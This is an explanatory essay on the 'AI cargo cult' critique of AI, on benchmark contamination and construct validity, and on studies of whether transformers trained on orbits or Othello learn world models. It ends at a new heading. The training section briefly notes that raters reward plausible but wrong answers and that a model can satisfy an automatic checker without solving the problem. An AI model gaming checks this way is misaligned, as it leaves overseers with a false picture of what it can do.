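# The "AI cargo cult" critique: pattern matching, benchmarks and real problems

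## What the "AI cargo cult" critique says and where it comes from

The "AI cargo cult" critique is a family of arguments against high hopes for artificial intelligence (AI). Its proponents hold that AI systems, or the people who build and buy them, reproduce the outward form of intelligence without what makes it work. On this view, promised benefits such as cures for disease will not arrive, or at least not through reasoning alone. The best-known statements of the critique are the essays *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) by Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, and *Cargo Cult AI* (2023) by Edlyn Levine, a physicist. Kelly's essay appeared five years before ChatGPT, and Levine's appeared a few months after its release. Kelly's central image is of Pacific islanders who pray for gods in aircraft to return with more cargo. Levine took hers from a speech unrelated to computers.

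### The replica airfield

In *Cargo Cult Science*, Feynman (1974) told Caltech's graduating class about South Sea islanders who had seen wartime aircraft land with goods and wanted the planes to return. They made runways, lit fires along the sides, and sat a man in a wooden hut with wooden headphones and bamboo antennas. The form was perfect, but no planes landed. Feynman, a physicist, used "cargo cult science" to describe research that follows the visible steps of investigation but is "missing something essential". He said it lacked a particular kind of honesty, which requires researchers to report everything that might make their result invalid, including facts that don't fit. Most later users of the phrase leave out this requirement. They keep the contrast between a correct form and an absent mechanism, and they judge whether the mechanism is there by results, the equivalent of planes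 landing.

Anthropologists mostly reject the popular story. *Cargo cults* (Lindstrom, 2018) traces the term to a hostile letter in a colonial news magazine in November 1945. Scholars then applied it to a wide variety of Melanesian movements, some decades older than the war. Around 1920, people at Vailala in Papua expected their ancestors to return on ghost steamships. "Cargo" could mean tinned food and money, but also salvation, respect or an end to colonial rule. The term fell out of favour in the 1970s as the colonies became independent. Some details in the AI essays are also doubtful. Kelly places the cults in Micronesia rather than Melanesia. Followers of a figure called John Frum on the island of Tanna expected American help, and American forces did land there in 1942.

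In *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor*, Shirriff (2025) blames much of the popular picture of cargo cults on *Mondo Cane*, a 1962 "shockumentary", and finds that replica runways appear only occasionally in the historical record. He also objects that programmers use the metaphor in contradictory ways, and that it turns people's response to forced labour and colonial rule into an amusing tale. The statisticians Megan Higgs and Andrew Gelman also argued in 2025 against calling bad research "cargo cult science". One of their reasons, which Gelman repeats in *Freakonomics, Nudge, etc*, is that the islanders were cut off from Western society, whereas many producers of junk science are well connected to the scientific and media establishment.

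These are good reasons to pick another phrase, but they don't affect the arguments about AI. The essays use the islanders only as an illustration, and what anyone built on Tanna has no bearing on whether a language model reasons or whether a cancer cure needs experiments.

### Four targets

A bigger problem with the phrase is that critics apply it to different things. Kelly applies it to people who, decade after decade, expect a superhuman AI to appear at any moment and deliver goods of unimaginable value. These people are waiting for something, not copying it. Levine applies the phrase mainly to the models, which show many signs of intelligence but, in her view, lack the rigour of scientific inquiry. She also warns that people who mistake a model's correlations for causes could form new cargo cults.

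In 2018 François Chollet, then a computer scientist at Google, said that people in the AI field "gravitate around cargo-cult practices", copying techniques without understanding why they work. Researchers were already arguing about this. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported that Google's Ali Rahimi had said in an award speech at the field's main conference that machine learning had become alchemy. Chollet's usage is probably the closest to Feynman's, because it concerns how people do research. It is also the least informative about whether AI will live up to its promises, because engineers can build something that works before anyone can explain it.

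More recently, critics have applied the phrase to firms and investors. Ed Zitron, a critic of the technology industry, writes in *Cargo Culture* that the industry has run out of ideas and has only a cargo cult left. *The Rituals of AI Adoption*, a consultant's blog post, describes executives who nodded along to an "AI-first transformation", added AI to their quarterly goals, attended webinars, and left the actual work unchanged. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, doesn't use the phrase but similarly complains that too many AI budgets come from press releases and fear of falling behind. He cites a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which a record net 38 percent of fund managers said companies were overinvesting.

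That is evidence about buyers, because a firm can waste money on a technology that works, as plenty of firms did with the early internet. But the investment case does connect to Kelly's argument at one point. *AI's double bubble trouble* (Thornhill, 2025) reports a suggestion by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that a company that built a superintelligence able to solve the world's hardest problems would probably be worth far more than any other company in history. That valuation depends on the assumption that the hardest problems remain unsolved for lack of intelligence, which Kelly denies.

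Most of the critique's substance is older than the phrase "AI cargo cult". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, arguing that early successes with games and simple proofs revealed little about ordinary understanding, which people mostly cannot write down as rules. A year later Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains that it swapped pronouns and added stock phrases, so that "You hate me" came back as "What makes you think I hate you?" Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who named a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then credited the program with understanding. He suggested naming it G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. ELIZA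 shows that fluency is weak evidence of understanding, because a program that understands nothing can converse fluently, but it can't establish whether every fluent program is like ELIZA. Bender thinks today's chatbots are fundamentally like it because, despite their complexity, they too only manipulate linguistic form.

### Kelly's five counter-claims

Kelly was answering a question he kept getting at talks: will AI become so much smarter than people that it takes their jobs and resources and drives them extinct? He thought that scenario rested on five assumptions without evidence, and he set five "heresies" against them:

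1. Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.
2. Human minds are not general-purpose, and AI minds won't be either, because every design trades one ability against another.
3. Cost will limit the imitation of human thinking in other materials.
4. No dimension of intelligence is infinite.
5. Intelligence is only one factor in progress.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, argues that all five points on the list could be true and superintelligence could still exist. It would only have to outperform people, which it could do without resembling human intelligence or being limitless.

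The third and fourth items depend more on argument than on evidence, so they can be addressed here. Kelly's argument about materials starts from the Church-Turing thesis, which he takes to mean that all computation is equivalent given unlimited memory and time. Real computers have limited memory and time, so two systems on very different hardware will run the same thinking at different speeds, and in the real world speed can be a matter of life and death. He concludes that only equivalent matter produces equivalent thinking, and that a very human-like mind would need something like wet tissue.

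The premise is fine, but the conclusion goes too far. Differences in speed come in degrees and can favour silicon as easily as neurons. The main problem is that the conclusion concerns how *human-like* a machine's thinking will be, and solving a problem doesn't require human-like thinking. Kelly himself gives the example of aeroplanes, which fly with a propeller bolted to a fixed wing, nothing like a bird. He also calls the alienness of AI its chief asset. He may well be right about the substrate, but that wouldn't settle whether the benefits arrive.

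Kelly observes that temperature, space and speed all have limits as far as science knows, infers that reason has one too, and asks why humans couldn't be at that limit. Even if reason has a limit, humans could be far below it, just as runners are far below the speed of light. It would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had stopped at the limit, given that a human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts. Kelly's own examples also count against the idea, because they show that humans are nowhere near the maximum in at least some dimensions. He says that calculators already beat people at arithmetic and that squirrels beat them at remembering where several thousand acorns are.

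He also complained, under the same heading, that he could find no evidence of exponential growth in AI performance, only in the resources going into it. When he asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about this, Kurzweil answered that exponentially growing effort adds capability one level at a time. This is a reasonable objection to the idea of an overnight intelligence explosion, but it leaves open how many levels there are.

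The cargo cult argument depends mostly on the fifth counter-claim, which rejects the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back. Kelly calls this belief "thinkism". His counterexamples are ageing, cancer and particle physics, where progress also requires running experiments and waiting for the results.

Kelly's essay ends by saying that AI will have more power to change the world than any earlier invention, and that by the end of the century it will "touch and remake everything in our lives". Readers who know only the title tend to mistake him for a sceptic about AI in general. He expects AI to speed up discovery significantly, and he supports work on making AI share human values. He says he could be wrong and puts the chance of a singularity (runaway self-improvement by machines) above zero. But he rejects the idea of instant breakthroughs, in which a machine thinks for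 a day and hands over working nuclear fusion. That claim is much narrower than "the planes will never land", and much easier to defend.

### Levine's four complaints

When Levine wrote, some researchers were describing GPT-4, then OpenAI's new model, as an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any general task a person can. She thought GPT-4 lacked the ability to ask and answer "why" and "how". Her explanation has four parts.

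The first is *universality*. A scientific theory gains credibility by predicting phenomena unlike those that suggested it. A neural network, she argued, makes accurate predictions only for situations like the ones in its training data, so a network trained on the positions of the planets would never arrive at a theory of gravity. Her point about *causal inference* is that networks are extremely good at finding correlations but can't identify the process that produced the data. Stork numbers, for example, correlate with human births, but storks don't cause births. A doctor who mistook a correlation found by a network for a cause could harm a patient.

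*Resource use* is a complaint about efficiency. Google's language model BERT trained on 3.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and went through them more than 40 times, while a child may hear 45 million words by the age of five. Levine puts the gap at a factor of about 3,000. The comparison leaves out everything a child sees and touches, but the gap is surely real. It affects what AI costs but is weak evidence about what a trained system can do, and Levine doesn't claim otherwise. She sees ample room for more efficient algorithms and wants researchers to look for them.

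*Nondeterminism* is the most philosophical of Levine's points. She argues that a network fed all the data in the universe still couldn't predict everything, unlike the all-knowing intelligence that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined in 1814. Her three reasons are that quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for individual measurements, that chaotic systems magnify tiny errors, and that some "inverse problems", where one reasons back from effects to causes, have more than one solution.

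All of this is true for any forecaster, human or machine. In a chaotic system, a small measurement error δ grows roughly as δ·e^(λt), where t is time and λ measures how chaotic the system is. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at about t = (1/λ)·ln(Δ/δ). An instrument ten times more precise extends the useful forecast by ln(10)/λ, and the next tenfold improvement adds only the same amount again. This limit doesn't depend on who is forecasting. Levine herself says that scientists can't predict specific outcomes in such systems either, so nondeterminism can't distinguish scientists from machines.

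Her best example does raise a real challenge, but it concerns mathematical reasoning rather than nondeterminism. In 1966 the mathematician Mark Kac asked whether one can hear the shape of a drum, that is, whether the frequencies a drumhead produces determine its outline. In the 1990s mathematicians proved that differently shaped drums can make exactly the same sound. A network that had learned to match sounds to shapes, but had met only one drum of such a pair, would confidently name the wrong shape for the other. A human listener would do no better, but people were able to prove that listening can't be enough, by reasoning abstractly about an equation. Most of the job candidates to whom Levine puts the question get it wrong. One can test whether AI systems are capable of this kind of reasoning.

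Levine, like Kelly, qualifies her argument. She reasons that AGI must be possible because human brains exist, so matter can be arranged into something as intelligent as a person. She also allows that a large enough neural network might mimic most of what a brain does, but she predicts that current methods won't achieve scientific thinking without new algorithms.

### Three claims that can come apart

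The two essays and the rest of the literature contain three separate claims. The *imitation claim* is that AI systems reproduce statistical patterns in their training data and do not reason about the problem. The *missing-inputs claim* is that real problems need data, experiments, a body or domain knowledge as well as intelligence. The *transfer claim* is that success on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, does not carry over to practical work. Levine mostly argues for the imitation claim and Kelly for the missing-inputs claim. People make the transfer claim whenever a model with excellent scores does poorly in office work.

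People often assert all three together, as if they were one thought. They aren't, and each can hold while the other two fail.

One part of the critique is that AI systems merely imitate. Graziani (2026) states this very directly in *The Coming AI Winter*, arguing that every AI system estimates the statistical distribution behind its data, optimises a decision rule and applies that rule to new cases, and that "this is all that is going on". Yet Graziani's own list of problems solved by such methods includes practical ones such as weather forecasting and protein structure prediction. If the imitation claim is true of a weather model, its forecasts are still just as useful.

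The missing-inputs claim is about problems, so it applies to any mind that tackles them and has no bearing on whether machines think. Even a flawless reasoner that imitated nothing couldn't know the result of an experiment that nobody has run. Kelly makes this point about human physicists, saying that even ones a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider.

Transfer can also fail by itself, as employers know from hiring graduates. Even if a system reasons well and has all the information it needs, its score on short, tidy tasks with clear instructions may predict very little about how it will do in a job that consists of long, untidy tasks with vague instructions.

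Separating the two claims matters because they need different evidence, and Feynman's test of whether the planes land only works if one knows which results are relevant to which claim. A correct solution to a previously unsolved problem would be strong evidence against the claim about imitation, but if the problem was in pure mathematics, it would not bear on the claim about missing inputs. A drug's failure in patients may mean that nobody had the right data, and it is weak evidence about whether the model that proposed the drug was reasoning.

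### How a language model learns

Most of the imitation claim's plausibility comes from how large language models learn. In the first stage, *pretraining*, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, or weights) processes an enormous quantity of text and predicts each token from the ones before it. The penalty for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. After each batch of text, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. Nobody programs in any grammar or facts. According to Communications of the ACM, "pre-trained" means that a model can serve many purposes after this stage.

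"Imitation" is a fair description of the network's training goal, which is to match what people wrote, but it's less clear that it describes the method the network learns. A small network trained to complete sums could store a table of answers or learn to carry digits as a schoolchild does. Either would reduce the penalty on sums it has already seen, but only carrying keeps working on new ones. Which method the network learns depends on its inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to adopt when many rules fit its data. We can't determine the method from the training objective, and this is the weak point in Graziani's argument and in Bender's. Finding out requires testing the network on cases it hasn't met.

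Developers then train the model further, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Bender describes it, data workers or users evaluate the system's outputs, and those evaluations help set the weights. This gives anyone who finds the cargo cult image persuasive a reason to worry, because raters reward answers that look good to them, and those answers can be wrong.

Another training method has become central since Levine wrote. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a coding task with tests to pass. The model makes many attempts at each problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training algorithm makes the steps in the successful attempts more probable. Resemblance to human writing is not rewarded at this stage, which is about as close as AI training comes to rewarding a model only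 for real results.

Levine described ChatGPT as a system designed to select the most probable next token, and held that its meaningful answers were a by-product of statistics. That describes pretraining reasonably well, but not a model that has since gone through a long second stage of training in which its answers were marked right or wrong. This doesn't refute the imitation claim, because researchers still disagree about how far reinforcement creates new abilities and how far it brings out ones already present from pretraining. Such training also depends on automatic checkers, which exist for arithmetic and code but hardly exist for bedside judgement or company strategy. Even where they exist, a model can sometimes satisfy the checker without solving the problem.

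### What a test score means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Nearly all the evidence about the imitation and transfer claims comes from benchmarks or from arguments about them, and this evidence commonly has two problems.

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. Machine-learning researchers have long tested systems on "held-out" examples, which are not used in training. Keeping the two sets separate is easy when one team controls both. But language models train on much of the public web, where researchers also publish their benchmarks, so the sets can overlap without anyone intending it. Suppose a model has seen 30 of a test's 100 questions and answers all of them from memory, then solves half of the remaining 70. It scores 65, though it would score only 50 if all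 the questions were new to it. Outsiders can't tell the memorized answers from the solved ones. Test designers can keep their questions secret, write new ones after the model has finished training, or change the names and numbers in old ones. Each remedy has drawbacks. For example, outsiders can't inspect a secret test, and new questions can enter later models' training data soon after publication.

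The other problem is *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. An uncontaminated test can still lack it. Feynman's speech gives an example, although the experiment has proved hard to trace. A psychologist named Young tried to train rats to enter the third door along from wherever he released them, but they kept going to the door where the food had been the time before. He repainted the doors, masked the smell and covered the corridor, and the rats still found that door because they could tell where they were from the sound of the floor. They had to learn the rule only after he set the corridor in sand. Without the sand, a test meant to measure the rats' memory for doors would have measured their hearing instead.

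Neural networks do something similar. Levine cites a system that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did much worse on images from other hospitals. It had learned to associate disease with irrelevant features of the images, including a metal token that staff placed on the patient. Its original score was accurate but didn't measure the detection of pneumonia alone. Bender makes a broader complaint that researchers took success on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, and SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, as evidence of general "visual understanding" and "language understanding", which neither benchmark could establish.

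*Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review led from the University of Oxford, examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of them set out to measure something abstract, such as "reasoning", without a clear or agreed definition. Only 16 percent used statistical tests when comparing models, so for most of them a reader can't tell whether a small lead is more than luck. The scores still have some value, but a claim such as "the model reasons at graduate level" is usually much stronger than the test behind it can support.

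An exam with a few dozen questions can certify a person because human skills tend to go together, and someone who can solve its problems can usually solve similar ones. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that this does not hold for AI, which can do excellently on some problems and fail surprisingly on others much like them. She quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If that is right, an exam score that would be good evidence about a person is much weaker evidence about a model, even without contamination. Poor validity can also make a benchmark understate what a model can do. A model that works out the right answer but writes it in a format the scoring program doesn't accept gets a zero, even if a person reading the answer could use it.

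## A model that predicted planetary orbits without learning gravity

Levine's claim that a neural network trained on planetary positions would never arrive at gravity comes from a thought experiment. In the late sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe recorded where the planets appeared in the sky. Johannes Kepler used those records to work out three laws, which describe the shape of a planet's orbit, how the planet's speed changes along it and how long an orbit takes. Isaac Newton later derived Kepler's laws from a theory of force that also covers a falling apple. Levine imagines giving Brahe's records to a neural network. She expects it to predict where the known planets will appear from Earth, but not to work for other planetary systems, or even for a different viewpoint in this one. It would be less general than Kepler's laws, and it couldn't improve by asking why planets move as they do.

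Kepler's laws are less universal than Newton's. They work for moons and artificial satellites but not for a falling apple. Newton's laws also work for cannonballs and tides, as MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) points out. Kepler's predictions of the planets were already very good, so Newton's main advantage was that he could answer new questions. A test of Levine's claim therefore has to include new questions too, because accurate orbits alone don't show whether a model has learned Newton's laws or only Kepler's.

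### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on orbits instead of text. It had 109 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. For each solar system, a program randomly chose a star of between half and five times the sun's mass, up to ten planets, and orbits shaped like those of known planets around other stars. The program then calculated each planet's path from Newtonian mechanics, leaving out the planets' pull on one another, which is very small compared with the star's.

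The researchers represented each solar system as one sequence of positions, recorded either every week or every six months. They divided each axis of the map into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens. The network learned to predict the next position much as a language model predicts the next word. The training set had 10 million sequences and 20 billion tokens, but contained no masses, speeds or forces.

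The network's predictions for solar systems outside its training set had an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect. When the network predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing that the planet hadn't moved.

One part of Levine's forecast was therefore wrong, because this network did work on other planetary systems. It had an advantage over the network she imagined, because it learned from millions of systems instead of one. But the more important part of her forecast was about Newton, and R² can't show whether that part was right.

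### Testing for a world model

Vafa and colleagues were looking for what researchers call a world model. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) uses the term loosely for a model that captures enough about how the world works to be useful beyond its training data. Vafa and colleagues define it more exactly as a set of possible *states* and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Everything that happens next depends only on this state.

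Their test relies on inductive bias, a learning system's leaning towards some of the rules that fit its data. According to a theorem with the name "no free lunch", no learning system does better than any other when averaged over every conceivable rule. A system that learns quickly in our world must therefore lean towards the kind of rule that holds in our world. If the network had learned Newton's version of the world, it should lean towards rules that depend on the Newtonian state. The researchers checked this with what they call an inductive bias probe:

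1. They made a small dataset of 100 examples. Each example paired an orbit with a number that they calculated from the orbit's true state, using a simple formula with random coefficients.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of the network on it, which means that they continued its training on the new task.
3. They had the copy predict the number for orbits outside the dataset.
4. They repeated this for 100 datasets and measured how closely the predictions for one orbit tracked those for another across the 100 copies.
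5. They did the same with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state directly.

Many formulas fit 100 examples, so the copies' predictions have no single right answer. The test is whether a copy predicts nearly the same number for two orbits in nearly the same state, whichever dataset it learned from. The oracle did this by design, but the transformer often made different predictions for orbits in very similar states and similar predictions for orbits in very different ones.

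### A different law for each sample

A more direct version of the test required the model to predict the force itself. Newton's law gives the pull between a star and a planet as F = G·m₁·m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Someone who knows the state can calculate the force directly from this formula.

Vafa and colleagues first fine-tuned the network on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the other 99 percent poorly. They then fine-tuned it to predict only the strength of the force, using 9,000 simulated systems plus two observations from each of the 1,000 systems they would test it on. Those two observations made the task easier, because the masses don't change within a system, so only the effect of distance was left to work out.

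To see what law the predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, in which a program searches through combinations of operations such as multiplication and sine for a short formula that fits the numbers. They ran it on five separate samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies. Here are Newton's law and two of the results:

| Source | Formula |
|---|---|
| Newton | F ∝ m₁·m₂ / r² |
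| First galaxy | F ∝ [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] · 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Second galaxy | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |

The formula for the second galaxy doesn't contain the distance, so the pull would be as strong far from the star as close to it. The researchers got a different formula for each of the five galaxies, and none was Newton's. When they applied the same procedure to the oracle's predictions, they got Newton's law all five times, so the procedure can find the law when the predictions follow it.

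The formulas describe the network's outputs. Nobody found them in its weights, so they don't show that the network was calculating sines of sines. Symbolic regression always returns a formula, and when the predictions are erratic, it will fit chance patterns in the sample. The five formulas are therefore good evidence that the network's force predictions followed no single law, but weak evidence that the network used five different laws.

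The researchers also considered whether their solar systems might have caused the failure, because a planet hardly moves its star. They trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and made the test easier. This time the formula was F ∝ m₁·e^(−r). The force at least decreases with distance, but it does so at the wrong rate and doesn't depend on the second mass.

### Enough of the board to find a legal move

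Vafa and colleagues found the same gap in Othello, a game in which two players place tiles on an 8-by-8 board. They trained five kinds of network on 20 million games, written as lists of moves. The state here is the board position, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. After training, each network's top choice for the next move was legal at least 99 percent of the time.

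Because a board game has a finite number of states, the probe reduces to two scores. Write m(x) for a fine-tuned copy's answer, either 0 or 1, to the sequence of moves x:

- *Respecting state* is the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when x and x′ lead to the same board.
- *Distinguishing state* is 1 minus the probability that m(x) = m(x′) when they lead to different boards.

Both are necessary, because a network that answered 0 to everything would do perfectly on the first. The researchers rescaled the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The transformer got 0.70 for respecting state and 0.62 for distinguishing it. A transformer with no training on Othello games got 0.71 and 0.84, so millions of games had left the network no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart. (The other four kinds of network did improve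 on the first score.)

The networks seem to have learned something coarser than the full board position. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the right one. The transformer also had more trouble telling two boards apart if they allowed the same moves, which makes sense because it was trained to predict moves. Other researchers have found similar collections of rules of thumb in language models doing arithmetic.

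The networks' incomplete representation of the board was still useful when researchers gave them new tasks, such as saying which colour had more tiles. The transformer trained on Othello got 96 percent right, against 75 percent for one without that training, and all five kinds of network benefited on all three new tasks. This is a problem for the all-or-nothing version of the imitation claim, because the networks had learned some of the game's structure, though not all of it, and what they learned helped with questions they hadn't met in training.

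### Ellipses from a long window, forces from a short one

Neither experiment explains why the orbit network failed to learn gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to three design choices and changed each of them.

The first was the division of each axis into 7,000 bins. The network began training with a random list of numbers for each bin, so neighbouring bins had no more in common than bins at opposite ends of the solar system. Applying an inverse-square law requires accurate distances, so the network had to learn from data which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa's team had released and found that it had only partly done so. The best linear prediction of a bin's position from its numbers had an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters.

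In experiments with a simple wave, the error in the learned map, 1 − R², was roughly 0.52·D^(−1.15)·V^(1.33), where D is the number of training tokens and V is the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Using fewer bins reduces the error but makes the positions less precise. Liu and colleagues preferred to drop the bins and give the network continuous coordinates, which are ordinary numbers.

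Vafa's team had tried continuous coordinates and found that they worked worse than bins. Liu and colleagues think the cause was accumulating error. A network that predicts an orbit step by step uses each prediction as input for the next, so small errors grow. Bins limit this growth by restricting each prediction to a fixed grid. Without them, the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The researchers addressed this with *noisy training contexts*. They added small random errors to the past positions during training but kept the correct next position as the target, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every training set size they tried.

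Better predictions still didn't produce gravity. For that, the researchers had to shorten the *attention window*, the stretch of past positions that the network can use. The reason lies in the form of Newton's laws. If Δt is a short time step, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a·Δt²

where r is now the position measured from the sun and a is the acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at its present speed. Only the acceleration is missing, and acceleration is force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees two positions has little choice but to compute something equivalent to the force.

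With a window of 100 positions, the network can also predict the orbit without calculating any force. The orbit is an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and a few numbers fix its size, shape and orientation. The network can estimate these numbers from all the points so far and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done.

To find out which method a network used, Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal signals, with weights chosen to match some quantity as closely as possible. If a simple sum is enough to read off the force, the network has done most of the work of computing it. These are the approximate R² values for the best layer:

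| Attention window | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

Windows of intermediate length gave intermediate results. The long-window networks also predicted orbits more accurately, which the researchers attributed to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. A developer who chose a network by its predictive accuracy, the usual measure of success, would therefore have picked one that fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, over one that used Newton's method.

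Levine was too pessimistic about Kepler. If one can read an ellipse's dimensions almost perfectly from a network, it has something close to his first law, although it can't state it. She was right that good prediction alone doesn't lead to Newton. But her stronger view, that neural networks can't get there without new algorithms, doesn't fit the short-window result. That network was an ordinary transformer with ordinary training, and three fairly small changes were enough to produce an internal quantity that tracked the force.

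### How much the short window gives away

The two-position window does give the network some of the physics. Two positions are enough only if the law of motion concerns acceleration, which was one of the things Newton had to get right. Someone who believed that force produces speed, as many people did before him, might have chosen a window of one. But the window contains no information about the inverse-square law or the direction of the force, so the network had to get those from the data.

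Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravity in 2023, after its designers had built in Newton's laws of motion. The assumption that the near future depends on the recent past is much weaker. Human scientists also start with assumptions, and this one holds for so much of physics that a researcher could reasonably try it on a system whose laws nobody knows.

The simplified data may be a bigger limitation. Liu and colleagues used one planet and one star, and the star's mass was the same in every example. In the original experiment the mass varied. Two positions aren't enough in that case, because they fit both a light star that bends the path a little and a heavy star that bends it a lot. The network would need at least a third position to distinguish them. A window of two therefore suits the problem partly because the researchers fixed the star's mass, and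 the result concerns how force depends on position, not the role of the masses.

The network did not output a law either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe finds only what someone thinks to look for, and they knew to look for force because of Newton's work. They speculate that a network that represents forces internally would do better in truly unfamiliar situations. Their evidence comes from probes, whereas Vafa's came from training the network on new tasks.

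### Whether the test destroyed the evidence

That difference in method is now in dispute. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that a 109-million-parameter orbit network learns a good deal of physics in its original training and loses it in fine-tuning. They repeated the orbit experiment but froze the network's weights and fitted a linear probe for the force. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the probe's readings correlated at 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. A probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing must account for some of the probe's accuracy.

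They also found that fine-tuning had weakened the signals for speed and distance, but not those for mass. They attribute this to fine-tuning data that were too narrow. Every example had a star of the same mass, and the network could reduce its error by discarding knowledge that these examples didn't require.

This is a serious objection to the test on our own solar system, which has only one star. It is weaker against the larger test, where the stars' masses varied and the formulas were still nonsense. The frozen network didn't contain Newton's law either. The probe was off by about 25 percent on average. The best formula for its readings was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term that depended on the distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by both masses. For the real solar system, the correlation for Venus fell to about 0.4.

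Vafa and colleagues did not rely on probes because a network can contain information without using it, just as a student may have the right formula in their notes and never apply it. But Internò and colleagues show that fine-tuning can mislead in both directions. In a simulation of an exploding star, their networks had predicted badly and the frozen probe found almost nothing, yet fine-tuning produced a respectable score because the network learned the task during the test.

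The two findings are probably compatible. The orbit network seems to have had a rough encoding of the force that was too weak or fragile to help it learn something new from a few examples. Under Levine's argument, that still counts as a failure, because scientists value a law of nature mainly for its use on new problems.

### From small networks to general ones

A network trained only on coordinates is very different from a general language model. It can't propose a formula, notice that the formula fails and try another, and its training data didn't include the concept of a force. Its limitations are some evidence of what prediction training produces by default, but they can't be assumed to apply to a system that has these abilities.

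Vafa and colleagues made a first attempt at the comparison in an appendix, using three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the force on it at ten of them. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the ten numbers were forces, and asked them to fill in the numbers for the other moments. Most of the results were poor, and none of the formulas fitted to them included the planet's distance from the sun.

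Newton's law appears many times in any training set that covers much of the web, so lack of exposure to it can't explain the models' failure. Either they didn't recognise that the law applied, or they recognised this but didn't carry out the hundreds of calculations correctly, and the test can't distinguish the two. The test also covered only five solar systems, and the models it used are now well behind the best ones.

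In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha describes a test closer to Levine's scenario. Panchekha simulated an Earth and a Mars over 30 years and recorded the sky as Brahe would have, but daily and about ten times more precisely. To stop ChatGPT Pro from simply recalling astronomy, Panchekha removed the labels and told it that the roughly 15,000 observations came from a "nanocircuit" with a simple, almost geometrical behaviour.

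The model worked for 67 minutes. It tried circles with different centres, added more and more of them, as ancient astronomers had done, and then tried a sum of two circles, which amounts to both planets orbiting the sun. It never tried elliptical orbits. After Panchekha revealed the answer, the model spent another 41 minutes checking it and concluded that the data supported it. This was a single run, and Panchekha concedes that hiding the fact that the positions lay on a sphere may have made the puzzle too hard. Even so, the model got as far as Copernicus using only measurements and a false story about where they came from, which the orbit network could not do despite its accuracy.

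A general model has also gone from particular cases to a general law on a problem whose answer nobody knew. Anthropic (2026) describes how physicists calculated by hand the amplitudes, which determine how likely a process is, for small numbers of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The expressions became enormous as the number of gluons grew. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, spotted a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model independently derived the same formula and proved it after about 12 hours. The model can't have copied the formula from the physicists, because they hadn't found it. They had, however, given the model exact expressions, whereas Kepler had only Brahe's measurements.

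## School arithmetic and what happens when problems are reworded

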